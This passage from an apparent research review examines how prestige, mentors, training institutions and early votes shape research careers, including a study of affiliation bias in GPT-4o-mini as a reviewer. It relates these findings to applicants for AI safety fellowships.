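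The names seem to have worked mainly by attracting attention. The IETF received about 80 new or revised proposals a week, averaging 23 pages each. People discussed a chair's proposal on more mailing lists when they could see the chair's name in the email. That discussion may have helped the authors improve the proposal, so an initial status effect could have led to a real difference in quality.

Hiding names had no detectable effect on another 1,326 proposals, most of which belonged to projects that IETF working groups had already taken on. About 47 percent of these proposals were published, and people probably read them carefully regardless of who wrote them.

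### Language models as reviewers

Language models now help write some peer reviews, and early evidence suggests that they also favour prestigious affiliations. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, ten papers from a leading American science journal. They attributed each paper to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less famous public universities in the same states. They then asked the model to act as an editor or a reviewer, and collected about 400,000 responses.

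In all three broad fields of science, the model gave lower quality scores to papers from the less famous universities. The effect on its recommendations to reject was smaller, and most of it was not significant under stricter statistical tests. Showing the model any author details lowered its rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points on average, about a quarter of the usual rate. In the experiment with Smith and Inoua, by contrast, human reviewers treated the unknown author worse than an anonymous one.

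The authors in this test were invented, so it can't show whether the model favours famous people. Howell and colleagues summarise another study, which covered more than 1,000 economics papers. In that study, language models could tell good papers from bad ones, but they rated the same papers higher when they carried the names of top male authors or elite institutions. In a third study, nine models tested on machine learning papers consistently favoured highly ranked institutions. Some biases were hard to see in the models' final scores but showed up in the probabilities they gave to each possible score.

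It may be harder to hide authorship from a language model than from a person. After Howell and colleagues removed the names from the ten papers, GPT-4o-mini still correctly identified who wrote six of them, because its training data included earlier versions or news coverage. They had to reword the titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising the papers.

The hundreds of thousands of responses all came from one model and concerned only ten papers, so they measure that model's bias on those papers precisely but show little about other models or papers. All ten papers were good enough for a leading journal, so the results don't show how much an affiliation would matter for a borderline paper. GPT-4o-mini is also far behind current models. If newer models have the same bias and several fellowships use the same model to screen applications, the bias could count against Ben every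 time he applies. Human reviewers' biases would at least differ from person to person.

### When a name is real evidence

A reviewer who favours a well-known author isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the author's earlier success is some evidence about the new work. A simple formula shows how a careful reader might use it:

estimate = w × impression from reading + (1 − w) × expectation from the name

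Here w is between 0 and 1, and is higher when reading the work is a more reliable way to judge its quality. Suppose Ana, who has been a fellow, and Ben, who hasn't, submit identical projects that read like an 8 out of 10. The reader knows that fellows' projects average 7 and other people's average 5. If w is 0.9, the reader gives Ana's project 7.9 and Ben's 7.7. If w is only 0.3, perhaps because the reader has ten minutes and doesn't know the topic, Ana's gets 7.3 and Ben's 5.9. Even when the reader isn't prejudiced, the name matters more when quality is hard to judge, as in the Howard Hughes study.

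Simcoe and Waguespack tested whether names were informative in this way. If the IETF had held chairs to a lower standard, the proposals by chairs that it published should have turned out worse on average. Instead, later IETF documents cited them more than other people's. Citations from patents showed no clear difference, and the results for citations from academic articles were mixed. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that chairs' names carried information about quality. But an average can hide favouritism towards weak proposals if chairs also wrote some exceptionally good ones. The people who cited the documents could also see the names, which may have influenced what they cited.

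Even when a name is informative on average, relying on it can be unfair to particular people. Ana and Ben were only one rank apart, but a sensible employer who knows only that Ana was a fellow will expect them to differ as much as the average fellow and the average rejected applicant do.

A famous name can also be counted more than once. An editor can already see who wrote a paper, and asks a reviewer to judge its contents. If the reviewer raises the score because of the name, and the editor also gives the name some weight, the author benefits twice from the same evidence. The same can happen in careers. Suppose a funder supports Ana partly because she was a fellow, and a conference then invites her partly because of the fellowship and the grant. Her CV now lists three achievements, but they are much weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. An employer who treats them as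 independent will overestimate her and may hire her as a result, which adds a fourth achievement to her CV.

### How much of this applies to newcomers

Most of these studies concern established people. The Howard Hughes investigators already ran laboratories, the IETF chairs were prominent engineers, and Smith had won a Nobel prize. Even the "younger" investigators, who gained the most from their appointments, were well into their careers. A fellowship gives a newcomer much less prestige than any of these distinctions, but newcomers also have much less other work to be judged on. The studies can't show which difference matters more.

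Evidence on newcomers is weaker. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares more than 21,000 articles from 71 computer science conferences. People who were new to a conference wrote a smaller share of its articles when reviewers could see authors' names, even after adjusting for the conference's size, age and reputation. But the comparison was not randomized, so conferences that show reviewers the names may be harder for newcomers to enter for other reasons.

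Applying to an AI safety fellowship is probably most like sending an unsolicited proposal to the IETF. Selectors have many applications, most of which will fail, and little time for each. A well-known mentor or programme on Ana's CV could persuade someone to read her application more closely. The name should matter less once an employer has seen her work or spoken to a trusted colleague who has supervised her, just as chairs' names made no detectable difference to IETF proposals that already had people's attention.

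## Does early work with an established researcher help a career?

Early work with an established researcher probably helps a career, but most studies overstate the benefit because established researchers attract strong students. The best evidence of a real benefit comes from Nazi Germany, where mathematics students did worse after their departments lost leading professors. All of this evidence comes from academic science.

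Newcomers who work with a successful researcher could do well later for four reasons. They may have been talented enough to succeed anyway, which would be a selection effect. They may also learn more, get credit because of the researcher's name, or meet people who later offer them work.

### The chaperone effect

In *The chaperone effect in scientific publishing*, Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018) used 6.1 million papers from 386 journals to study whether scientists can publish in a journal such as *Nature* if they have never published there before. They treated the last author of each paper as the senior one, as many fields do, and sorted these senior authors by their history with the journal. "New" authors had never published there, "chaperoned" authors had published there only in a more junior position, and "established" authors had already been last author there.

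For example, F. J. Weissing was last author on his first paper in *Nature*, in 1999, so he counted as new. By his next one, in 2007, he was established, and O. Leimar was one of his coauthors. A year later, Leimar published his first *Nature* paper as last author, so he counted as chaperoned.

For each journal, Sekara and colleagues divided the number of chaperoned authors by the number of new ones. This ratio is hard to interpret alone, because people who often write in large teams will usually appear in the middle of a list before they appear at the end, even if the order means nothing. So they shuffled the names on every paper, calculated the ratio again, and compared the two:

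C = (chaperoned ÷ new in the real order) / (chaperoned ÷ new in the shuffled order)

If a journal has 60 chaperoned authors for every 100 new ones, and 40 for every 100 after shuffling, C is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A value above 1 means senior authors have been junior authors in the same journal more often than expected by chance.

| Field | Average C | Papers with authors in alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|
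| Mathematics | 0.73 | 75% |
| Physics | 0.91 | 31% |
| Chemistry | 1.01 | 23% |
| Medicine | 1.21 | 14% |
| Biology | 1.41 | 18% |
| *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* | 1.68 | 21% |

The value for mathematics is probably low because the field lists authors alphabetically, so the last author is often not the senior one. The main conclusions held when Sekara and colleagues removed all papers that listed authors alphabetically.

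Researchers with more junior papers were also more likely to become senior authors in *Nature*. The chance was about 10 percent after one junior paper and nearly 20 percent after four. In the specialist journal *Physical Review D*, it was 25 percent regardless of how many junior papers they had.

Sekara and colleagues think that junior authors learn how to frame a paper for a particular journal, write the cover letter and deal with editors. In *Nature*, papers by new senior authors received only about half as many citations over five years as papers by chaperoned and established authors. Sekara and colleagues had expected the new authors' papers to be cited most, since outsiders might need better work to get in. The result counts against the idea that editors accept weak papers from familiar people, though familiar names may also attract citations.

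C could be above 1 even if junior authors learnt nothing. Most people are junior before they are senior, and many keep working on topics that suit the same journals. Shuffling the names removes this normal progression, so the comparison counts it as part of the chaperone effect. The method also counts people as chaperoned even if the senior author of their earlier paper was new to the journal too. Sekara and colleagues had no data on rejected papers, so they couldn't test whether experience improves the chance of acceptance.

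### An early paper with a top scientist

In *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) asked whether even one paper with a top scientist can change a career. They defined top scientists as the 5 percent most cited in their discipline in a given year. They studied 22,601 researchers in four disciplines. About 31 percent of these researchers had written with a top scientist within three years of their own first publication.

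Juniors who hadn't otherwise stood out gained the most. Among those outside the top 10 percent for publications, citations and institutional prestige, 27.2 percent of those with a top coauthor were top scientists in the twentieth year of their careers, compared with 15.7 percent of those without one. Among juniors in the top 10 percent on all three measures, more than 75 percent became top scientists, and having a top coauthor made no difference.

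For a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues took junior researchers with no more than ten citations in their first three years. They paired those who had a top coauthor with others who didn't, but had similar numbers of papers and citations and worked at similarly prestigious institutions. The table shows citations to papers that both groups published from their fourth to their twentieth year.

| Discipline | Pairs | Citations with an early top coauthor | Citations without | Difference |
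|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell biology | 468 | 316 | 247 | 28% |
| Chemistry | 1,443 | 260 | 210 | 24% |
| Neuroscience | 1,602 | 315 | 273 | 15% |
| Physics | 1,362 | 343 | 249 | 38% |

The advantage lasted well beyond the early paper. Part of it came from writing more papers, but citations per paper were also 14 to 24 percent higher.

However, the sample included only people who had published for at least 20 years. About a quarter of them were top scientists by then, five times the share in their disciplines as a whole. The study can't show whether having a top coauthor helps people stay in science, which may be the most important effect for a newcomer. If having one does help, the people who stayed without one may have been unusually able, and the table would understate the benefit.

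Matching also can't correct for ability that three years of publications don't reveal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that top scientists may attract the best students, but they find a real benefit more plausible because their results are so consistent. I don't think consistency is strong evidence of a real benefit, since top scientists probably attract good students in every discipline.

A separate analysis of the whole sample, which adjusted for people's early records, also found a much smaller advantage. Having a top coauthor multiplied the odds of becoming a top scientist by between 1.14 and 1.19. For someone with the sample's average chance of about 25 percent, that is a rise to 27 or 28 percent. Selection could easily explain a gap this small. Suppose able juniors have a 40 percent chance of becoming top scientists and others have 10 percent. If juniors with top coauthors included ten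 more able people per hundred than other juniors did, the gap would be 3 points even if coauthorship had no effect.

Studies that start from successful people provide even weaker evidence. *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* (Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo, 2023) reports that over 95 percent of prominent researchers had at least one of four early advantages, such as a prominent coauthor or a job at a top university. But many people who never became prominent must have had one too, and it is impossible to tell how much these advantages matter without knowing how many did.

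### Mentors who later won prizes

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to reduce the selection problem by looking at mentors before they became famous. They compared students of scientists who later won a prize with students of scientists who never did. Before the prize, the two groups of mentors were similar on eleven measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. Students couldn't have known who would win, so both groups should have attracted equally able students.

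The future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. After adjusting for other differences, including the students' own citations, Ma and colleagues put these figures at 2.1 and 1.4. The adjusted figures are probably closer to the truth, but they may be too low, because good mentoring could have increased the students' citations.

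The two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities. For about ten years, the students of future prizewinners had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37 for the other group. After that, they overtook the other group.

Ma and colleagues infer that the future prizewinners passed on tacit skill, which is hard to write down and is learned by working together. It could include choosing problems, framing questions and presenting results well. Such skill might take years to benefit a career, which would explain the slow start. Merton's laureates described learning much the same things from their own teachers.

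But nobody measured tacit skill directly, and there are other possible explanations. Some mentors had won their prizes by the time their students pulled ahead, so a famous mentor's name or recommendation could have begun to help them. The results were similar for students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize, but even those students could have benefited after their mentor won. Some students may also have helped with the prizewinning work, in which case their ability contributed to their mentors' success too.

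### When universities lost their professors

A better test comes from events that removed professors for reasons unrelated to their students. In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied how the dismissals affected PhD students in mathematics.

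German universities lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. These 41 had produced 47 percent of the professors' research, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians, while many departments lost none.

Waldinger used records of 690 people who earned mathematics PhDs in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations, then compared how students' outcomes changed in departments that the dismissals affected differently. He compared each department with its own past, so Göttingen's long record of attracting stronger students than most departments doesn't distort the result. The table shows the estimated effect of raising department quality by one standard deviation, a measure of how much departments typically differed.

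| Student outcome | Average | Effect of a better department |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These are large effects. Times Higher Education reported that Waldinger had ruled out the explanation that the remaining professors had too many students each.

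Selection could still play a small part. Students at the time changed university about once on average, so some of the strongest may have left the damaged departments. But even those who finished in 1938 had typically started university in 1930, well before the dismissals. Waldinger got the same results after excluding Jewish students, who faced persecution themselves.

The study measures the quality of whole departments, so it doesn't show how much one supervisor matters. Losing a professor halfway through a PhD may also do more harm than never having had that professor. Most of the dismissed mathematicians emigrated quickly, so students lost the professors' teaching, reputation and contacts at once. The results are good evidence that access to strong researchers matters, but they can't show which kind of access matters most.

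A companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of the local department did not affect professors' productivity, though it was very important for PhD students. Professors depended more on the quality of their coauthors. The likely reason for the difference is that established scientists have contacts elsewhere, while students mostly rely on the people around them.

Recent evidence from economics suggests that selection explains more. Angrist and Diederichs (2025), in *Dissertation Paths*, studied eight elite American-style PhD programmes, where a minority of advisors supervise most of the students. Students of productive advisors published more, but these advisors may just attract the best students within their school. If so, having them wouldn't improve the school's total results. When the researchers compared schools' total results, they found much weaker evidence that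 advisors cause their students' success. The evidence was strongest for advisors who did a lot of research themselves.

Both findings may be right. A student at an elite economics department who doesn't get the most sought-after advisor can usually find another good one, whereas a student in Göttingen in 1934 had far fewer potential advisors left.

### Skills, names and introductions

Waldinger's results make it unlikely that selection explains everything, but the other three explanations are harder to tell apart. The future prizewinners' students rose slowly, which fits learning better than introductions, because introductions should have helped them get better first jobs. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) also points to processes that publication records miss, such as students treating their advisors as role models. It reports that the strengths of students' publications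 differ with their advisors' career stage, so the most senior mentor isn't necessarily the best for every purpose.

A famous name can sway reviewers, as the experiment with Smith and Inoua showed, but that probably doesn't fully explain the advantage Li and colleagues found. Among juniors who hadn't stood out early, those with a top coauthor later received more citations even for papers they wrote without any top scientist. Readers of those papers couldn't have been impressed by a famous name in the author list, although the earlier collaboration may have helped the junior get a job with better students and equipment.

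Li and colleagues also found some evidence that top coauthors introduce early-career researchers to other top scientists. In the matched pairs, people with an early top coauthor later wrote with top scientists they hadn't worked with before more often than their matches did, by 33 percent in cell biology, 39 percent in neuroscience, 58 percent in physics and 79 percent in chemistry. This looks like cumulative advantage in the strict sense, though if the first top scientist chose them for their ability, later ones may have too.

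### The cost of staying close to a mentor

Working with a famous mentor can also hold someone back. Readers may give the mentor most of the credit for joint papers, as Merton's laureates complained. Someone who stays on the mentor's topics may also take longer to become known for their own ideas. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) distinguishes staying on the mentor's topics from staying within the mentor's circle of collaborators, which can bring early success but make it harder to explore new directions.

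Ma and colleagues found that students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them, and suggest that too many joint papers make a student look dependent. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) similarly links continued collaboration with an advisor to less academic success.

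These patterns don't prove that leaving a mentor helps, because strong researchers may find it easier to start their own projects, while struggling ones may need their advisor for longer. In economics, *Dissertation Paths* found that writing papers with an advisor had no effect on later output.

A second mentor may help a researcher become independent without working alone. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who trained under one mentor for their PhD and another as a postdoc. Those who combined ideas from both were more likely to succeed, and the postdoctoral mentor mattered more than the PhD mentor. This is also only a correlation, and people who can combine two lines of research may be unusually able to begin with.

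Mentors may not reward independence. In an older study that Ma and colleagues cite, 62 highly productive mentors named their most successful protégés, and they overwhelmingly chose people whose careers were nearly identical to their own. If AI safety mentors have the same bias, Ana might get a better reference by staying on her mentor's topic, even if another topic would be better for her in the long run.

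### What this could mean for AI safety fellows

There seems to be no public data on coauthorship in AI safety, so it isn't known whether fellows who publish with well-known mentors do better than similar fellows who don't. The closest evidence from computing is the study of computer scientists and their doctoral advisors, which covers people who already have a PhD.

A fellowship may have a smaller effect than the academic studies suggest because it is so short. Many of the juniors who wrote with a top scientist in Li's study were probably PhD students in that scientist's laboratory, so their one paper may have come with years of training. Three months may be enough for a fellow to get an introduction and a reference, but it is a short time to learn how to choose good research problems.

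As with the NIH fellowships, the effect also depends on whether people who miss out can find another mentor. Newcomers to AI safety often have few contacts in the field, so they are more like the students Waldinger studied than the professors.

Fellowships could run a small version of Waldinger's test. After accepting fellows, mentors sometimes drop out for unrelated reasons, such as illness or a new job. Several programmes could pool these cases and compare the affected fellows with those whose mentors stayed.

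## How far does the institution where people train decide where they end up?

In American academia, where people earn their PhD strongly predicts where they work, and few become professors at a more prestigious university than the one they came from. How much professors publish seems to depend more on where they work than on where they trained, partly because prestigious universities give them more students and postdocs to work with. Nobody seems to have measured either pattern in AI safety.

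### Ranking universities by their hires

A hiring network maps which institutions hire people trained at which others. Each arrow represents a professor and points from the university that awarded their PhD to the one that employs them. The table shows 20 professors at four made-up universities, leaving out anyone who stayed where they trained.

| PhD from | Works at North | Works at East | Works at West | Works at South |
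|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | – | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| East | 5 | – | 3 | 2 |
| West | 1 | 0 | – | 2 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Researchers turn this into a prestige ranking by finding the order in which the fewest people move up. In the order North, East, West, South, six people moved up, five from East to North and one from West to North. Swapping North and East reduces the number to two, one from North to East and one from West to North. Every other order has more moves up, so the ranking is East, North, West, South, and 10 percent of the professors moved up.

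South comes last because none of its graduates became professors at the other three, and it would still come last if all of them had taken excellent jobs at Google. The method puts such departments at the bottom because, if they were at the top, everyone they hired would have moved up. A commenter on a 2015 blog post, *hierarchies in faculty hiring networks*, thought it would put them at the top. The ranking measures only how well a university places its graduates as professors, which is a real limitation in computing, where many people with PhDs join companies.

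Ranking the universities in the most favourable order also makes any network look somewhat hierarchical. East trained ten of the 20 professors and hired only one, so with East at the top, half of all moves would lead down from it even if employers chose at random. Researchers therefore shuffle the arrows, keeping the number of professors each university trained and hired the same, and check whether the real hierarchy is steeper than the shuffled ones.

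### Where American professors come from

Two large studies have used hiring networks to study universities in North America: *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks* (Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore, 2015) and *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The second used a different ranking algorithm, in which a department is prestigious if other prestigious departments hire its graduates.

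| | Clauset and colleagues | Wapman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | Nearly 19,000 | 295,089 |
| Institutions | 461 | 368 |
| Fields | Computer science, business and history | 107 fields |
| Concentration | 25% of institutions trained 71–86% of professors | 20.4% of universities trained 80% of US-trained professors |
| Professors who moved up | 9–14% | 5–23%, depending on the field |

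Even institutions near the top differ widely in how many professors they produce. According to the press release *It takes more than merit* (2015), the ten leading institutions in each field produced 1.6 to 3 times as many professors as the next ten, and 2.3 to 5.6 times as many as the ten after that.

In both studies, the real hierarchies were usually steeper than the shuffled ones. Clauset and colleagues found them 19 to 33 percent stronger than differences in the number of graduates could explain. Wapman and colleagues found a significantly steeper hierarchy in 94 of their 107 fields. Employers therefore seem to prefer graduates of prestigious institutions, even after accounting for how many there are.

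The gap also widens after hiring. Professors who trained at universities that produce few professors are nearly twice as likely to leave in any given year as those who trained at the main producers. Wapman and colleagues don't know why. These professors may have weaker contacts or worse jobs, or they may more often find that academic work doesn't suit them.

Neither set of figures shows how likely a particular PhD student is to become a professor, because hiring networks include only people who became one. *An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition in Canadian mechanical engineering* reports that only 15 percent of American doctoral graduates in 2015 obtained a faculty position within three years. Individual results also vary so much that Wapman and colleagues warn against using their averages to predict anyone's career.

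*The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks* (2021) tests whether hierarchies like these could sustain themselves. In one simulation, a university's chance of placing the next professor is proportional to the number of its graduates that other universities have already hired. This rule best reproduced the inequality in the real networks. BMC's *Hiring for prestige reinforces steep and persistent hierarchies in academia* (2021) adds that, of the four other rules tested, only a preference for similar institutions also produced realistic hierarchies. Universities hardly changed position in the simulations. But a university that was always better at choosing or teaching students would also stay near the top, so the match with real data doesn't prove that past hires cause new ones.

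### Does a famous university indicate ability?

Clauset and colleagues thought the differences were too large to reflect merit alone. Inside Higher Ed reports that they argued merit alone could explain them only if people from the top ten departments were two to six times as productive as people from the third ten.

Miuccio, Liu and colleagues (2017) replied in *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* that a small difference in ability between two groups can produce a large difference in their hiring rates when few people are hired. Suppose ability at two universities follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and averages 55 at the first and 50 at the second. If employers hire everyone who scores above 50, they take 69 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. If they hire only those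 above 70, they take 6.7 percent and 2.3 percent, so the first university places almost three times as large a share of its graduates. At a cutoff of 80, the share is more than four times as large.

This is a good objection to inferring favouritism from the job figures alone. It also applies to AI safety, where some fellowships accept only a few percent of applicants. If graduates of one university won three times as many places per application as graduates of another, they might be only slightly stronger on average.

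The evidence that academic hiring works this way is weaker. Miuccio and colleagues scored 1,871 psychology students by adding up the impact factors (average citation rates) of the journals each had published in. Students at the top ten universities averaged 11.7, compared with 5.7 elsewhere. The two groups overlapped heavily, but a twofold difference in averages isn't obviously small. A student's publications also depend on their laboratory, so the score may include advantages that the university supplied. Miuccio and colleagues say that their results don't show that hiring is meritocratic.

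Where people end up probably depends on both the prestige of where they trained and how much they have published. Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, modelled the hiring of 2,659 computer science professors. The strongest direct influences on where they got jobs were the difference in prestige between the training and hiring universities and how much the candidate had published.

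### Where people train and where they work

In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of the training university from that of the employer. They studied the careers of 2,453 professors at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada.

One comparison paired professors who worked at similarly prestigious universities but had trained at universities of different prestige. The professor with the more prestigious training didn't publish more papers than the other in the first five years of the job, but received 301 more citations on average. A second comparison paired professors with similar training and similar earlier records who had taken jobs at universities of different prestige. The one with the more prestigious job published 5.1 more papers in five years and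 received 344 more citations.

The results varied a lot between pairs. The person with the better job published more in only 57 percent of them. The median advantage in citations was 112, lower than the average because a few people were cited very heavily.

Way and colleagues also looked for signs that prestigious departments choose people who are already productive. People hired by a department ranked ten places higher had published, on average, only 0.28 more papers in the five years before hiring. Prestigious departments also didn't seem to push out less productive people, since professors left at similar rates everywhere. But hiring committees also read reference letters and meet candidates. If they can spot promise that publications don't reveal, some of the apparent benefit of a more prestigious job is a selection effect.

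Comparing people in similar jobs has a different problem, collider bias. Suppose a department hires anyone with at least 80 points, and a PhD from a famous university adds ten. Someone from a famous university then needs 70 points for ability, while someone from an unknown one needs 80. If the two publish equally after being hired, the famous university may have taught its graduate something that made up the difference. Equal output among people who got the same job is therefore weak evidence that training has no effect.

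Training can also matter a great deal without directly making anyone more productive, because it affects who gets the better job. Way and colleagues describe this as "locking in" past success. Someone gets a better position partly because of an earlier one, and the new position then helps them do more. Cumulative advantage could work this way even if employers later judged everyone only by their output.

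### More people to do the work

Prestigious universities may make professors more productive mainly by giving them more help. In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) studied 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines and separated the papers they wrote with members of their own research groups, such as students and postdocs, from their other papers.

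Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in the 12 disciplines where they normally publish with their groups, and 1.05 in the other 13. The whole difference came from papers written with group members, since professors in both sets of disciplines wrote about the same number without them (0.74 and 0.78 a year).

Elite universities have far more people to fill such groups. In the 12 disciplines, the most prestigious tenth of institutions had on average 4.2 times as many funded students and postdocs per professor as the least prestigious tenth. Group members published at almost the same rate everywhere, so elite groups produced more mostly because they were larger.

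Zhang and colleagues conclude that this advantage in labour largely explains why elite researchers publish more, but their averages also allow for other causes. With each tenth of the way up the university ranking, professors averaged 0.06 more group papers and 0.04 more other papers a year, so group papers account for about 60 percent of the increase by this measure.

They also followed 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career. Three to four years later, those who moved to places with more funded researchers averaged 0.9 more group members than similar professors who moved to places with fewer. This is better evidence than a comparison of different universities, because it adjusts for what each professor was doing before the move. Still, professors who expected to expand their groups may have chosen places where they could. The researchers also counted only group members who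 had published with the professor, so their measure of group size partly reflects output.

If elite professors' main advantage is the labour of a larger research group, their longer lists of papers are a poor guide to individual ability. Like the resources Ana gains from a fellowship, the papers are real, but another professor with the same group might have produced as many. Larger groups also train more future applicants for academic jobs, which helps elite universities continue to dominate hiring.

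### Who gets into *Science*

Researchers at prestigious universities also get more of their papers into leading journals. *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026) analysed 110,303 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* over five years. According to CU Boulder's *Want to get published in a top-tier journal?*, the journals accepted 11.6 percent of papers whose corresponding authors worked at the most prestigious institutions, compared with 3.4 percent for the least prestigious.

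These are raw acceptance rates, and the papers differed in other ways. Papers with ten or more authors were three times as likely to be published as those with five or fewer. Suppose a journal accepts 15 percent of papers from large teams and 5 percent from small ones, wherever the authors work. If large teams write 70 percent of the papers from elite universities but only 20 percent of those from elsewhere, the journal will accept 12 percent of the elite universities' papers and 7 percent of the others, even though it ignores prestige.

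LaBerge, Zhang and colleagues report in *Manuscript Characteristics Associated With Editorial Review and Peer Review Outcomes* that prestige remained strongly associated with success in regressions that also examined characteristics of authors and manuscripts, including team size, topic and country. One of the researchers, Aaron Clauset, is a deputy editor at *Science Advances*.

Adjusting for team size makes sense when testing whether editors favour famous universities. But it can underestimate how much a famous university helps its researchers, because the university may have supplied the team.

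The associations were generally stronger when editors first screened papers than during peer review. Most submissions went no further than that first screening. Science and Humanity Lab's *Five years of submissions to Science and Science Advances* traces 68,047 submissions to *Science*, of which 11,845 reached peer review and 4,181 were accepted. The acceptance rate was therefore about 6 percent for all submissions and about 35 percent for those that reached peer review.

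Editors who must reject most papers quickly may rely on prestige, as other readers seem to when they have little time to judge quality. But editors might also be recognising better work, and the weaker association in peer review could arise because editors had already rejected the weakest papers. The experiments with hidden names are better evidence of bias, and Science and Humanity Lab suggests that these journals run similar ones.

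### Family wealth and early research experience

Advantage starts to accumulate before the PhD, since someone must first get into a good programme. In their 2026 preprint *Mentored research experiences bridge the wealth gap in PhD admissions*, David, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied 175,702 PhD applications to one American university. They estimated family wealth by matching applicants' permanent addresses to property records and subtracting the remaining mortgage from the home's value. They also searched the applications for mentions of organised programmes in which undergraduates do research under a mentor.

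The paper concludes, as its title states, that such experience bridges the wealth gap in admissions. An early opening would then be able to offset inherited advantage as well as add to it. But these programmes choose their participants, so those who took part may already have been stronger or more determined than other applicants with equally little money. The measure of wealth also leaves out many people, because it requires an American home whose listed owner has the applicant's surname. This excludes families who rent, who often have the least money.

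Mentored programmes can help poorer students only if those students can afford to join them. The same applies to the unpaid part-time fellowships that people often advise newcomers to AI safety to do first. Someone who has to work evenings to pay rent may miss the fellowship that would have made up for having less money.

### Do AI safety programmes work like elite universities?

There seems to be no public data on which universities AI safety fellows come from, and no hiring network that covers moves between universities, AI companies and safety organisations. The nearest evidence is from academic computing. Wapman and colleagues found that only 13 percent of professors in mathematics and computing worked at a more prestigious university than the one where they trained, but their data leave out people who went to work for AI companies.

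A list of fellows' universities would be easy to misread without knowing where the applicants studied. If half of a programme's fellows came from ten universities, that would suggest a preference for those universities only if they supplied much less than half of the applicants. Even then, as Miuccio and colleagues showed, a high bar could turn a small difference in ability between groups of applicants into a large difference in how many places they get. The LinkedIn profiles that Christopher Clay collected to study moves between fellowships could probably show where fellows studied, but not who applied.

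Like an elite university, a selective fellowship gives Ana a name that employers recognise, a mentor, and money for computing that she would struggle to get elsewhere. Its alumni may later choose new fellows or hire for safety organisations, and may trust a programme they know. Since many fellowships don't require a PhD, they could also give graduates of little-known universities a credential that employers respect. But if the selectors favour the same famous universities as everyone else, a fellowship would mostly help people who already have an advantage.

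The ranking method would not transfer easily to fellowships. Universities both train and hire people, so their graduates can move up or down the ranking. Most fellowships train people for other organisations to hire. A ranking that put every fellowship above every employer would contain no upward moves, whatever the quality of the fellowships. Researchers would need to compare how likely each programme's alumni are to end up at different organisations, or study organisations such as Anthropic that both run a fellowship and hire researchers.

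Fellowships are also much shorter than PhDs. A professor at an elite university may have extra students and postdocs for decades, whereas Ana's extra resources run out after about three months unless she gets an extension. If the academic results carry over, her next workplace will affect her output more than the fellowship did. The fellowship could still matter a great deal by helping her get that job, particularly if the employer relies on her mentor's reference.

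The prestige ranking of AI safety programmes is newer than that of universities, so it could change faster. If employers favour programmes in proportion to their past hires, early placements matter most, as the first draws do in Pólya's urn. A few lucky placements now could therefore help determine which programmes employers trust later, and a good new programme has a better chance of catching up now than it will once the field is large.

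## Do early votes shape reputations on research forums?

Early votes probably affect how much attention and approval a forum post receives, and so may affect its author's reputation. The experiments that support this took place on music, news and fundraising sites, and none measured the size of the effect on the forums AI safety researchers use.

The main research forums are LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and AI, and the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site run by the same team. According to Transformer, some researchers publish their findings mainly, or at least first, on LessWrong. Ben can post there without being admitted to a programme, but his post's success may depend partly on who happens to read it first.

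As with careers, records of past success can't show how much early votes matter, because a post that does well both early and late may just be good. Researchers have avoided this problem by assigning early success at random.

### Eight parallel music charts

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

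The eight worlds are like reruns of the same history, which career records can't provide. A song's popularity among the people who saw no counts, and so chose independently, served as a measure of its quality.

In all eight worlds, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than among people who chose independently. Which songs became hits also varied from world to world. Salganik and colleagues measured this variation by averaging the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. If a song had 10 percent of the downloads in one world, 6 percent in another and 2 percent in a third, the differences would be 4, 4 and 8 points, for an average of 5.3. The differences between the eight worlds were larger than those between random halves of the independent group.

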